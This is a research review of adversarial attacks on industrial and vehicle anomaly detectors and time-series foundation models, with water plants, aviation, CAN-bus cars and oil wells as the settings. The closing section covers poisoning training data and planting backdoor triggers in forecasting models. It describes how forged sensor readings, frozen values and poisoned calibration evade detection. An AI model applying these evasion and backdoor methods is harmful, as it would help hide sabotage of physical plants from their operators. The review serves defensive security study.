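An attacker who had learned how the sensors normally move together needed far less control. The black-box version of this attacker had eavesdropped on normal traffic but did not know the detector's design. This attacker cut the detector's recall to 0.36 by controlling only the WADI sensors attached to one controller, or to 0.45 if unable to read any other sensors. Sixteen hours of normal data was enough to bring recall down to 0.24 when the attacker controlled every sensor.

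Erba and colleagues also ran a live trial on WADI, disturbing the plant five times for 1 to 22 minutes each. The detector caught four of the five disturbances when they were not concealed and none when they were, whether or not the attacker knew the detector's design. The trial was small and the attacker controlled every sensor, but it showed that an attacker can forge readings in real time while a plant is running. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites a related result from Zizzo and colleagues, who hid real attacks on SWaT from a forecasting detector by falsifying an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors.

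Erba and Tippenhauer then tested whether crude forgeries could fool four published detectors. The attacker had no knowledge of the plant's physics and used replayed readings, random noise or a frozen average value. Three of the detectors failed against at least two of these forgeries. The frozen value reduced the pressure forecaster's recall to 0, although a person watching the screen would notice a reading that never moves. A forecaster predicts a constant very well, so the residual is close to zero.

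The fourth detector, a classifier, held up because it compared three sensors with one another and with their own readings 100 steps later. Its recall stayed at 1.00 under noise and frozen values. Only replay lowered it, and the replay had to cover all three sensors to bring recall to 0. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed the comparison over time, a frozen value defeated the classifier completely. When they removed the comparison between sensors, every forgery defeated it completely. Because they changed one thing at a time, this is good evidence that linked sensors provide the protection. However, they tested only three simulated sensors and did not try an attacker who knew the classifier's internals.

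Jia and colleagues gave the attacker that knowledge, along with control of all the data passing between SWaT's instruments and its controllers. In their headline result, the detector's accuracy fell from 89.40% to 28.84% when the attacker changed sensor readings by 10% and also falsified the reported positions of valves and pumps. Accuracy counts both missed anomalies and false alarms, and most of this drop came from false alarms. Recall was still 0.84, but precision had dropped from 0.96 to 0.12, so only about one alarm in eight was genuine. The detector missed more anomalies under the milder attack in the table.

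SWaT also has fixed rules, one of which requires the inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds if the first tank's level falls to 500 mm. These rules caught 88.12% of the falsified data, which brought accuracy back up to 86.11%. The attacker then adapted, using only the rule checker's pass-or-fail answers, and accuracy fell to 39.56%. Recall was 0.76 and precision 0.14, so this attack too did more to discredit the detector with false alarms than to hide anomalies from it. Jia and colleagues did not test whether the attack would have let someone damage the plant.

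All of these attackers acted after the detector had been trained on clean data. Contaminated training data is a separate threat. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) examines it for eleven detectors on SWaT.

### A detector trained on adversarial samples

One obvious defense against false readings is to train the detector on them. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) did this for SWaT in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* and reported 95% accuracy on real attack data not used in training, though that figure overstates the result.

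The test data contained 449,919 records, one for each second, of which 53,900 came from attacks. A random forest, one of the three classifiers in the study, flagged nothing and was still 88% accurate because most records were normal. The best classifier flagged 34,060 attack records, or 63%, and missed 19,840. It raised no false alarms on the 396,019 normal records. Mustafa and colleagues also list a recall of 1.0 for it, but they calculated that figure for normal records. Its recall on attack records, the usual measure, is 0.63, similar to that of the older detectors before anyone attacked them.

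The "unseen" test data were also not fully independent of the training data. The researchers made their 112,480 adversarial samples by altering records from the attack dataset they later used for testing. The classifiers never received the original records, but they did learn from modified versions of the same 36 attacks. A fairer test would have kept some attacks out of both sample generation and training.

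The test also did not measure resistance to concealed attacks, because its attack records came from ordinary sabotage of the plant, with no attempt to evade this detector. Jia and colleagues had earlier trained classifiers to recognise concealed attacks, and found that success on one set of attacks often did not carry over to others. On SWaT, a random forest trained on 10% changes to sensor readings recognised new examples of the same size with 99% accuracy, but its accuracy on 1% changes was 50%, no better than chance.

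### TimesFM as a second detector

A zero-shot model, by contrast, needs no examples of attacks. In June 2026, Anand and colleagues tested TimesFM as a second detector behind one that uses the plant's equations. They ran all their experiments in simulation. One plant was a weight oscillating on a spring, with three sensors, and the other was a standard model of a power network with 14 connection points and 34 measurements.

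In the replay test on the spring, the attacker recorded 21 steps of normal readings and began replaying them on all three sensors at step 71. TimesFM raised a continuous alarm from step 91, while the equation-based detector raised one only from step 91 to step 93. An operator could easily have dismissed that short alarm, because the equation-based detector also gave false alarms in 2.8% of normal steps, compared with 0.5% for TimesFM.

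The attack still ran for 20 steps before the steady alarm began. The spring completes one swing in about 21 steps, so the recording covered almost exactly one swing and joined the genuine readings with hardly a jump. The alarm began at about the time the recording started to repeat, which suggests that a longer recording might have stayed hidden for longer, though Anand and colleagues did not try one.

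On the power network, TimesFM raised alarms throughout the replay, while the equation-based detector did so only at the beginning. TimesFM also gave slightly more false alarms than intended. The researchers attribute this to estimating its normal errors from a short stretch of clean data.

In a harder test, the attacker knew the plant's exact equations and the first detector. The attacker used false readings to corrupt the state estimate, which is the operator's calculation of what the plant is doing (for the spring, the weight's position and speed). The readings pushed the estimate as far as possible while keeping the first detector's alarm rate within its normal variation. As designed, they got past that detector on both plants. TimesFM caught them on both plants, and in all ten trials on the power network.

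The two detectors can give different results because they check the readings against different predictions. The equation-based detector predicts each reading from its current state estimate, and the attack shifts that estimate a little at a time, so the next false reading seems to fit. TimesFM has no state estimate for the attack to shift. It predicts by extending the recent pattern of readings, and false readings that satisfy the equations may still break that pattern.

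The power-network attack was also short, lasting one second (50 steps of 0.02 seconds). A real saboteur might spread the same manipulation over hours, and slow changes are the hardest for a forecaster to detect when it starts from the latest readings.

### When the attacker knows about TimesFM

Neither of those attackers knew about TimesFM, so Anand and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who could query the TimesFM detector and had to evade both detectors at once. They used the spring again, this time with a single sensor. The attacker shifted the state estimate by 0.637 when evading only the equation-based detector, on a spring whose weight starts 1 unit from its resting position. When the attacker also had to evade TimesFM, the average shift was 0.007, or 91 times smaller.

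If that 91-fold reduction held in general, it would be very valuable, because an attacker who can stay hidden only by doing almost no harm is hardly a threat. But the experiment, which the researchers call preliminary, is too small to establish this. It had ten trials, and in each the attacker had only 20 rounds to improve the false readings. The search started from the attack designed for the other detector, which may be a poor starting point, and the researchers scaled the result to keep TimesFM's alarm rate within its limit. Some of the reduction may therefore reflect a weak search.

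The attacker also had less access to the model than a real attacker could get, since TimesFM's weights are public. Gradient attacks damaged TimesFM's forecasts far more than black-box attacks did, and the same could be true for anomaly detection.

Using one sensor helps the attacker by removing the contradictions between sensors that usually expose a forgery, but it leaves open how well the method would work in a large plant. This version of TimesFM forecasts each channel separately, so it lacks part of the protection that made Erba and Tippenhauer's fourth detector hard to fool. Anand and colleagues did not test a frozen value, the forgery that completely defeated the older single-sensor forecaster.

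### Long anomalies in real plant data

Results from a real plant are much less favourable to TimesFM. Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, ran it zero-shot on the SWaT data, with a window of 100 readings for each of the 51 channels. They summed the forecast errors and raised an alarm when the total passed a threshold. TimesFM's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was close to 0, even though the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test data.

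TimesFM's forecasts failed as a detector because the forecast error jumped when an attack began and again when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between. Once the window contained only abnormal readings, which takes 100 seconds at one reading a second, the model forecast them as accurately as normal ones. Long attacks were therefore hidden for most of their duration, even though no attacker had tried to deceive the model.

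Uray and colleagues also fed TimesFM's internal representations of the data to a separate outlier detector. This raised the F1 score to 0.480, but principal component analysis, a classical method, scored 0.833. That method learns one fixed description of normal operation from the whole training set, so a long attack stays abnormal by comparison. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) also reports low scores on SWaT, with 21 out of 100 for TimesFM and 29 for Chronos on a variant of F1. However, Uray and colleagues cite *ChronosAD*, which reports strong results across many datasets from a detector that uses Chronos's internal representations.

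Part of the conflict with Anand and colleagues comes from how detectors are scored. F1 falls with every abnormal second a detector fails to flag, whereas an operator may need only one clear alarm at the start. Uray and colleagues therefore suggest using TimesFM to detect changes. But they also found that errors spiked briefly in normal operation whenever a signal changed sharply. At a plant where pumps and valves switch all day, an operator would have to tell those spikes from the start of an attack.

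The rest may come from how readings are handled after the first alarm. Anand and colleagues stop adding readings to the window while an alarm is on, so the forecast cannot adapt to the attack. This addresses the failure on SWaT if the start of the attack triggers an alarm. If the attack begins gently enough to avoid one, the false readings enter the window as usual. The rule also makes long alarms harder to interpret, because a forecast from old readings will soon differ from a changing signal, whether the new readings are false or genuine.

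### Does this conflict with the attacks on TimesFM's forecasts?

TimesFM made a good attack detector in one study, even though it was the easiest model to mislead in the forecasting tests by Zhang and colleagues. The attackers in the two studies had different aims and means, which may explain the contrast.

| | Attack on forecasts (Zhang and colleagues) | Adaptive attack on the detector (Anand and colleagues) |
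|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make the forecast wrong, or steer it | Corrupt the state estimate without extra alarms |
| Detector to evade | None | Two |
| Access to TimesFM | Full weights, or forecasts only | Queries only |
| Search | 300 gradient steps in the strongest attack | 20 rounds of queries |
| Readings changed | Up to all 128 in a window, chosen separately for each window | One sensor |

A forecast that jumps when someone tampers with the input is bad for planning, but it can help a detector because the jump creates a large residual, which triggers the alarm. TimesFM's sensitivity may therefore expose an attacker who does not account for the model.

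The same sensitivity makes false alarms easier to cause. An average gradient attack would produce an error of 13.6 bar for the pressure sensor, nine times its alarm limit of 1.5 bar. The real effect could well be smaller, because a detector forecasts only the next reading, while the attacks by Zhang and colleagues mostly targeted the next 48. Anand and colleagues measured false alarms in normal operation but did not test attacks meant to cause them.

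Sensitivity could also help an attacker hide, because someone who can steer the forecast can try to make it match the next false reading and so keep the residual small. Zhang and colleagues' gradient attacks could steer TimesFM towards a gradual drift, which a patient saboteur would want. But their attacker could change the same reading differently in each window, which is impossible at a live sensor, and did not have to evade any other detector. The adaptive test included both constraints but gave the attacker little knowledge and little time, so it does not show how TimesFM would fare against a live attacker who has its weights.

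## What has been tested in aviation, road vehicles, and oil and gas?

Researchers have attacked TimesFM, Moirai and other foundation models on data from power grids, road detectors, shops and simulated machines, but apparently not on data from aircraft, cars or oil wells. In those three sectors, some teams have measured the accuracy of pretrained models and others have attacked smaller models trained for a single task, so the attack results don't cover the models a company might now want to adopt.

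The pretrained models in these studies are also used for monitoring rather than control. They estimate how long a machine will last, forecast pressures in an aircraft's air supply, detect collisions for an insurer or help an engineer identify an event in an oil well. A wrong answer could cause an unnecessary inspection or hide a fault, but it would not move a valve or a brake by itself.

### Estimating how long an engine will last

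Airlines want to know an engine's remaining useful life, the time left before it fails. They don't run engines to failure, so most public research uses C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines. Each record covers one operating cycle and contains 21 sensor readings and three operating settings.

Foundation models forecast sensor readings, so researchers have to adapt them to estimate equipment's remaining life. They usually freeze the model's weights and train a small network to make the estimate from the model's embeddings, the internal numbers that represent a stretch of readings.

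*Grounding Time-Series Foundation Models in Digital Twin Topology for Predictive Maintenance* (Ma, Flanigan and Bergés, 2026) tested MOMENT, Lag-Llama and early versions of Moirai, Chronos and TimesFM on the C-MAPSS engine data. Even the strongest of these performed much worse than the best models built for the task, and the gap widened when the engines ran under several operating conditions.

Relating sensors to one another seemed to help a lot, plausibly because a hotter engine may be worn or may simply be working harder, and only the other sensors can show which. But Moirai was the only one of the five models that could relate sensors (Moirai 2.0 no longer does), so the improvement may have come from other differences between Moirai and the rest.

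Ma and colleagues then added a map of the engine that shows which sensors monitor which components and how the components connect. When the network could relate only sensors on connected components, its error was 2.7 to 4.2% lower than when it could relate any two sensors. With the map, a frozen model matched or beat the best dedicated models in some tests.

El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results on real equipment, though not on aircraft. In *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, they used a frozen Chronos-2 to estimate the remaining useful life of two types of Nokia device, with failure dates from repair logs. For the type with 87 sensor channels, the average error was 44 days, compared with 88 days for the best of the other methods. For the other type, the errors were 64 and 95 days. The team split the data by date,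 not by device, so the same units may appear in both training and test data, which would make the task easier than judging a new unit.

Errors on the 87-channel type roughly halved when the window grew from 5 hourly readings to 80. Zhang and colleagues found that longer windows made gradient attacks more damaging, so an operator might have to balance accuracy against robustness to these attacks. El-Ghoussani and colleagues left missing sensors and changed operating conditions to future work and did not test attacks.

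### Real flight data

The best aviation data come from bleed air systems, which take compressed air from the engines, regulate its pressure and temperature, and supply it to other parts of the aircraft. *Leveraging Large Self-Supervised Time-Series Models for Transferable Diagnosis* (2025) describes BasGPT, a large model for the bleed air systems of the Airbus A320 and A330 and the Chinese C919. It predicts normal behaviour and detects anomalies, and training on the older aircraft improved its results on newer ones. BasGPT is a specialist model, unlike TimesFM and Chronos, which are trained on many unrelated kinds of series.

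Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pneuma*, tested general-purpose foundation models on airline data. The team, which includes staff of China Southern Airlines, collected recordings from 71,451 flights of the Airbus A320 and A321 and the Boeing 777 and 787, made between December 2021 and June 2026. They contain about 921 million time steps and cover nine fault scenarios that the researchers matched to maintenance logs, such as a leaking air duct or a failed pressure valve. (The 787 compresses its cabin air electrically, but its sensors produce similar data.)

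In the forecasting test, each model predicted pressures, temperatures and other readings as the aircraft moved between phases of flight, such as from climb to cruise. The foundation models were not trained on the aircraft, but they received the five previous flights as input. Ten other models were trained on each dataset separately.

DLinear, a simple linear model, had the highest overall score, 76.65. Toto-2.0, the best foundation model, scored 70.95, followed by Chronos-2 with 70.67, TiRex-2 with 70.12, TimesFM-2.5 with 69.22 and Moirai-2.0 with 67.45. On one A320 dataset, Toto's error was 46% higher than DLinear's. On the 787 data, however, Chronos-2 had the lowest error of all 15 models. An airline with years of recordings could therefore do better with a simple model of its own, while a foundation model looks more useful for an aircraft type that has just joined the fleet.

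Pneuma also provides a cleaner test than C-MAPSS of whether models benefit from the links between sensors. Lin and colleagues ran Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 with each sensor alone and with all sensors together, and all three forecast better with the sensors together. Because the comparison is within each model, the gain must come from the links. Nobody has yet measured how much one falsified sensor would worsen the forecasts for the others.

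The researchers did not test foundation models on fault detection, but their results for other models show how hard the task is. They set each alarm threshold so that the detector flagged at least 10% of the last 100 flights before a fault. The best detector trained only on normal flights was right in about 23% of its alarms, averaged over the nine datasets. The best classifier trained on labelled faults was right in about 60%. Normal flights vary so much that early symptoms are easy to miss, so an attacker might need to do little to hide a fault.

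None of Pneuma's three tasks involves altered inputs. The team also removed flights with missing variables or corrupted sensor streams, so the scores apply to clean recordings.

### The 2020 attack on engine-life models

The attack evidence for aviation is older and comes from simulation. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, Mode and Hoque (2020) attacked three small networks that estimated remaining life on C-MAPSS. Two, an LSTM and a GRU, were recurrent networks, which process readings in order and retain information from earlier ones. The third was a convolutional network (CNN), which detects local patterns.

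The test used 37 engines with at least 150 cycles of data each. The researchers measured root mean square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. They compared a single-step gradient attack with one that takes 100 small steps, then tried the changes produced by the 100-step attack on networks other than the one they had been calculated for.

| Network | Error without attack | Rise, one step | Rise, 100 steps | Rise, 100 steps, calculated on another network |
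|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.92 | 231% | 394% | 284 to 293% |
| LSTM | 5.83 | 234% | 451% | 235 to 388% |
| GRU | 5.77 | 194% | 446% | 223 to 318% |

The direct attacks produced relative error deviations between 1.9 and 4.5. Most foundation models had smaller deviations under gradient attack in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, though TimesFM's was far larger. The comparison is loose because the data, error measures and attack limits all differ.

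It is also unclear whether the altered readings are as stealthy as Mode and Hoque say. They limit the changes to 0.3 on a normalised scale. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could move a reading by almost a third of its range, which an engineer might well notice. If one unit is a standard deviation, the limit is close to the lowest level that Zhang and colleagues used.

The last column matters most for security because the attacker in those tests did not need the target's weights. These attacks transferred much better than attacks between foundation models did, perhaps because all three networks were trained on data from the same simulated engines.

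An error figure like this also combines estimates that are too short, which lead to costly early overhauls, with estimates that are too long, which could keep a worn engine in service. To assess safety, an airline would need to know how often an attack made the estimate too long, and by how much.

The attacker in this study has physical access to the aircraft and connects a device to its internal network. Mode and Hoque cite a 2019 US Department of Homeland Security alert, which warned that someone could record and inject false data this way on certain aircraft. The alert concerned a CAN bus, a type of network also used in cars.

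### The network inside a car

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that control parts such as the engine, brakes, steering and lights. Most of them communicate over the Controller Area Network, or CAN, which Bosch developed in 1986. A CAN message, or frame, has an identifier that shows what it is about, a length code and up to eight bytes of data, which might hold a speed or a brake position. Every unit on the network receives every frame. If two units start to send at once, the frame with the lower identifier goes first.

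CAN has no encryption and no way to check who sent a frame. Its designers assumed that outsiders could not reach the network, but cars now have Bluetooth, mobile connections and diagnostic ports. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked a Jeep Cherokee remotely. An attacker who takes over one unit can send frames that appear to come from another, so the units that use the car's speed cannot tell a false value from a real one.

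Some models use the signals in this traffic to infer information about the car and its driver, while others, called intrusion detectors, check the traffic for false frames.

### A pretrained model for car insurance

In *Foundation CAN LM*, Esashi, Lertpongrujikorn and colleagues (2026) built a model of the first kind. The team, which includes staff of Toyota Insurance Management Solutions, had 90 days of data from about 10,000 vehicles and used nine of those days for pretraining. The model has about 50 million parameters and was trained to fill in hidden values. Its input is 44 signals, such as speed, braking and gear, sampled once a second in 10-second windows. Like BasGPT, it is a specialist model trained on only one kind of data.

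The researchers then fine-tuned the model for two insurance tasks. For collision detection, they compared it with a statistical model that insurers already use, whose inputs experts had refined over years. The table shows F1 scores.

| Task | Foundation CAN LM | Existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Detect collisions, 10 normal windows per collision | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| Detect collisions, 100 normal windows per collision | 54.2% | 65.3% |
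| Identify which of eight parts of the car was hit | 32.6% | 27.4% |

The pretrained model did worse than the other method on collisions but better on the point of impact, where neither did well. The gap on collisions widened as they became rarer, and on real roads they occur in far fewer than one window in a hundred. Esashi and colleagues wanted to show that one model could serve several tasks, not that it could beat every existing method, and the results support that aim.

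The model has separate tokens for missing values, invalid values and values outside the expected range, so it can distinguish a dead sensor from an impossible reading. However, a careful attacker would send false readings within the normal range, which receive ordinary tokens. The evaluation measures accuracy on the two insurance tasks and does not include any attacks.

### Attacks on intrusion detectors

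Researchers have attacked intrusion detectors much more often, but these are small models, most far smaller than Foundation CAN LM. In *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks*, Zenden, Wang and colleagues (2023) used traffic from a 2010 Hyundai Sonata and calculated altered frames using one simple neural network. These frames worsened the performance of three of the four detectors in the study, even though the researchers had not calculated them for most of those detectors.

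Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, tested how much an attacker needs to know. They attacked six detectors on two public datasets, ReCAN and CarHacking. One detector, CANdito, was an autoencoder, four were recurrent networks that predicted the next message from earlier ones and measured the residual, and the sixth was a simpler network that ignored the sequence of messages over time. The attacker with full knowledge had the detector, the one with partial knowledge had only the detector's training data, and the one with no knowledge had only data from a similar car. The last two had to build a substitute detector and use it to calculate their changes to the messages.

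On ReCAN, attackers with full knowledge lowered the detection rate by up to 60 percentage points, those with partial knowledge by up to 39, and those with none by up to 43. The 43-point drop, larger than any with partial knowledge, came from a special case in which the target was the simplest of the six detectors and the attacker's substitute happened to have the same design.

CANdito was the most robust detector. It detected 98% of an attack that sends random values. Changes calculated on CANdito itself lowered this to 89%, and changes calculated on a different detector lowered it to 86%. Forecasting attacks on Time-MoE also did more damage when they were calculated on a different model, so CANdito's own gradient may likewise be a poor guide to the most damaging changes.

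When an attack forced a signal towards a chosen value, the changes that hid it often pushed the signal back towards normal. The detector then missed the frames, but they no longer did what the attacker wanted. In some tests where the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the changes made the attack easier to detect. A detection rate alone doesn't show whether the missed attacks would still have worked.

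### False alarms and missed attacks

Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, tried to hide attacks and to cause false alarms. They used ROAD, a dataset of about three and a half hours of traffic from a real vehicle on a test stand. Their five detectors were a small neural network and four methods based on decision trees, which classify a frame through a series of yes-or-no tests on its values. Each detector classified each frame separately, using its eight data bytes. The attacker could change each byte, which holds a value from 0 to 255, by at most 1 or at most 5, depending on the test.

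False alarms were hard to cause. The detectors flagged at most 1.8% of the altered normal frames in any test. But CAN traffic is fast, so even a low rate can produce many false alarms. In the data from an attack on the reversing lights, the single decision tree's rate rose from about 0.4% to 1.4%. At 1,000 frames a second, this would mean 14 false alarms a second instead of 4. A carmaker would have to combine many frames before raising an alarm, even without an attacker.

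Missed attacks rose much more. The table shows the share of malicious frames that each detector missed before and after the most damaging changes, when the false messages indicated that the reversing lights were on.

| Detector | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.8% | 95% |
| Random forest | 1.7% | 93% |
| XGBoost | 2.1% | 93% |
| Extra trees | 1.8% | 50% |
| Neural network | 11% | 46% |

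The decision tree therefore missed 14,433 frames instead of 273. The other attacks gave mixed results. For example, the extra trees model still caught every frame of random data but missed almost all the frames that falsely reported the reversing lights as off. It had already missed 43% of those without any alteration.

The study also reports that the neural network missed 100% of altered frames in an attack on the engine temperature reading. That figure is based on six frames, and the network had already missed all 88 frames of that attack before anyone altered them.

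The gradient calculations probably do not account for all of the high miss rates. Hossain and Moriano used three gradient methods, and in the test shown in the table, two of them left the tree-based detectors' miss rates unchanged. Only the third raised them, and it differs from the others in starting from a random change. The trees may be sensitive to any small change, because values just above and just below a threshold can lead to opposite answers. A test with purely random changes of the same size would settle this.

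The researchers limited the size of the changes but do not claim that the altered frames would still have had their effect on the car, and Longari and colleagues' findings suggest that some might not. The miss rates are good evidence that these detectors are fragile, but weaker evidence that someone could exploit this to do damage.

### Oil and gas wells

The main public dataset for oil wells is 3W, from the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,228 recordings with up to 27 variables each, such as pressures, temperatures, flow rates and valve positions, sampled once a second. Of these, 1,119 come from 42 real offshore wells, 1,089 come from a simulator, and experts drew the other 20 by hand.

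3W covers normal operation and nine kinds of problem, including the unexpected closure of a safety valve deep in the well, violent surges of liquid and gas, and hydrates (crystals that can block a pipeline). It has 594 real recordings of normal operation and 343 of unstable flow, but only six of a sudden blockage in the valve that controls production and four of a sudden rise in water and sediment. Any attack test on the rarest events would have to rely mainly on simulated data.

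Petrobras deliberately left data faults in the real recordings. Across all recordings, about 66% of the variables have no data, partly because the simulated and hand-drawn recordings lack 20 of the 27. Another 10% are frozen, meaning they never change. All 6,095 frozen variables come from real wells, where they make up about one variable in five. Some may just reflect valves that stayed open.

Frozen sensors are so common in 3W that a model trained on it may treat them as normal. Someone who froze a pressure reading to hide a problem would therefore be imitating an everyday fault. Frozen values were also one of the crude forgeries that defeated older detectors at water plants.

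The readings are also smoother than those from a live sensor. Petrobras's archive does not hold a value for every second, so its software fills the gaps with straight lines between stored values. A forecaster may look more accurate on such data than it would on a working well, and a small alteration might stand out more.

Recent work on 3W deals with events that were not in a detector's training data. In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells*, Lopes, Vieira and colleagues (2026) added Qwen3.5, a general language model rather than a time-series foundation model, to an existing system that detects and classifies events. Qwen3.5 receives descriptions of known events and a summary of how two pressures and two temperatures changed, but not the raw readings. It then generates an explanation for engineers of what might be happening.

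In the main test, the researchers removed some kinds of event from the descriptions and checked whether the model labelled those events as new. It did so for 548 of 611 segments (89.7%). That rate does not measure how often the model would label a familiar event as new, so a model that labelled everything as new would score 100%. The language model was a weak classifier on its own. Its first choice among the nine kinds of event was right for 35.1% of segments, and the right answer was among its first three choices for 63.9%.

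It did somewhat better at checking proposed labels. The researchers gave it 149 correct labels and 38 wrong ones, picked at random from the other kinds of event. It accepted 67% of the correct labels and rejected 74% of the wrong ones. Of the labels it accepted, 91% were correct, but about 80% of all the labels were correct to begin with.

Lopes and colleagues write that a lack of explanations currently keeps systems like this out of operational use. Their own addition would advise engineers without directly affecting a well. None of their three experiments involves falsified readings. The evidence also includes no attack tests on other well, drilling or pipeline data, and no statements by operators that they run time-series foundation models on their equipment.

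### Which combinations nobody seems to have tested

The table lists each sector's models and the attacks on them. Tests may exist even where an entry reads "None found", since airlines, carmakers and oil companies may not publish all of theirs.

| Sector | Model type | Data | Attack tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | General foundation models (Ma and colleagues) | Simulated engines | None found | – |
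| Aviation | General foundation models (Lin and colleagues) | Real airline flights | None found | – |
| Aviation | Specialist pretrained model (BasGPT) | Real flights | None found | – |
| Aviation | Small networks (Mode and Hoque) | Simulated engines | Gradient attacks | Error up 194 to 451% |
| Road vehicles | General foundation models | Real vehicle signals | None found | – |
| Road vehicles | Specialist pretrained model (Esashi and colleagues) | About 10,000 real vehicles | None found | – |
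| Road vehicles | Four small detectors (Zenden and colleagues) | Real car | Altered frames | Three of four harmed |
| Road vehicles | Six small detectors (Longari and colleagues) | ReCAN and CarHacking | Altered frames, three levels of knowledge | On ReCAN, detection down by up to 60, 39 and 43 points |
| Road vehicles | Five small detectors (Hossain and Moriano) | Real vehicle on a test stand | Altered frames | False alarms at most 1.8%; up to 95% of reversing-lights-on frames missed |
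| Oil and gas | General foundation models | Real wells | None found | – |
| Oil and gas | Language model as adviser (Lopes and colleagues) | Mostly real wells | None found | – |

The most important gap in all three sectors is that no one has tested an attack on a general foundation model using real equipment data. Results from smaller models can help predict what such a test would find, but not the size of the effect.

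A frozen foundation model used to predict engine life would probably be vulnerable. An attacker could download the frozen part, which holds nearly all the weights. Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters, and the network that El-Ghoussani and colleagues added for their 87-channel device has about 300,000. The attacks on C-MAPSS transferred between networks that had no weights in common, so they should transfer at least as easily between two systems built on the same frozen model. Keeping the choice of model secret would give an airline some protection.

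The results for cars may be too pessimistic. The detectors that failed most badly checked one frame at a time, so they could not detect that a speed was inconsistent with the engine data or with its own value a moment earlier. A model like Foundation CAN LM reads 44 signals over 10 seconds and could in principle detect both. But it takes only one reading a second, so it could miss a burst of false frames between readings.

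The closest evidence for oil and gas wells comes from water plants, which also have pumps, valves and pressure sensors. Comparing sensors with one another at these plants made forged readings much harder to hide. A well with many missing or frozen sensors allows fewer comparisons, so a detector that resists forgery at a fully instrumented plant could be easier to deceive on that well.

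## Can training data or a downloaded model be poisoned?

Yes, an attacker can poison a forecaster, at least when a company trains or fine-tunes it on data the attacker can alter. Several teams have planted backdoors this way, so that a certain input pattern, called the trigger, makes the model produce a forecast the attacker chose. Apparently nobody has publicly backdoored a general time-series foundation model during pretraining.

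A backdoor does nothing until someone puts the trigger into the model's input, so protecting live readings still helps. But a trigger may cover only a few readings on some sensors, so the attacker needs much less control over the plant to activate the backdoor than most attackers described so far need.

### Where tampering could enter

An attacker can poison public pretraining data without access to the developer or the plant, by getting altered series into an archive before a developer copies it. The Wikipedia page views in TimesFM's training data are an obvious candidate, because anyone can try to raise a page's count by loading it repeatedly. Developers also reuse one another's collections. *EIDOS* (2026) describes a training set of over 170 billion values, of which about 83 billion came from Chronos's released training data and 23 billion from GIFT-Eval's. One altered archive could therefore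 affect several models that plant operators regard as independent.

An attacker needs more control to tamper with a published checkpoint, the file of weights that users download, because they have to train the model or replace the file. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022) evaluates such an attack on classifiers. In its scenario, the attacker controls the whole training process, and the victim downloads the model and checks its accuracy on their own data. A backdoored model can pass that check because it behaves normally without the trigger. Checking the file against the developer's digital fingerprint would reveal a swapped file, but not that the developer had trained on poisoned data.

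To poison fine-tuning data, an attacker needs to edit the company's historical records or a dataset the company gets from outside. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights.

An attacker who controls only a sensor may be able to poison a model through routine retraining, provided they can keep falsifying the sensor's readings while the plant collects new training data. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) showed this for detectors that operators retrain as a plant changes. False readings during retraining taught the detectors to miss a later attack. These detectors were autoencoders for individual systems, far smaller than a foundation model.

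A zero-shot model doesn't need retraining, but its alarm limits are still calculated from plant data. If an attacker adds enough noise during the next calibration to double the standard deviation of the pressure sensor's residuals, the alarm limit rises from 1.5 to 3 bar. A reading 2 bar above the forecast then no longer raises an alarm.

### How a forecasting backdoor differs from one in a classifier

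To plant a backdoor in a classifier, an attacker typically adds a trigger to some training examples and changes their labels, for instance by marking vibration recordings of worn bearings as healthy. A forecasting model has no separate labels, because the correct answer is the sensor's next reading. The attacker therefore edits the series itself, inserting the trigger followed by a false continuation, and the model learns to predict that continuation after the trigger.

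*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the false continuation has to look plausible because someone might see it in the training data. To use the backdoor later on live data, the attacker has to choose the false readings without knowing what the sensor is about to measure. The paper also reports that people find altered series harder to spot than altered pictures or text, so human review offers little protection.

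Training windows overlap, so one alteration appears in many of them. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the number as L + H + k − 1, where L is the length of the input window, H the length of the forecast and k the number of altered readings. If the input and forecast are each 12 readings long and 11 readings are altered, 34 windows contain at least part of the alteration. Many contain only a fragment, which makes it hard to sort windows into clean and poisoned.

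### What the attacks achieved

BackTime (Lin and colleagues, 2024) was the first backdoor attack on forecasting models that use several linked series. The attacker could edit the training data but not control how the model was trained. The team used five datasets: three of Californian road traffic, one of weather and one from an electricity transformer. They altered 30% of the variables at 3% of the time steps. Each model forecast 12 steps from the previous 12.

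On one of the traffic datasets, the triggered forecasts differed from the attacker's chosen pattern by 17.5 on average. The same models' normal forecasts differed from real traffic by 18.2, so the models matched the false pattern about as closely as they normally matched real traffic. Clean models had an error of 17.3 on real traffic, and a company with no clean model for comparison would hardly notice the difference. With a crude random trigger, the forecasts differed from the pattern by 22.0, compared with 35.6 for clean models, so much of the effect did not depend on sophisticated design. Two anomaly detectors that searched the training data for the altered stretches did little better than guessing.

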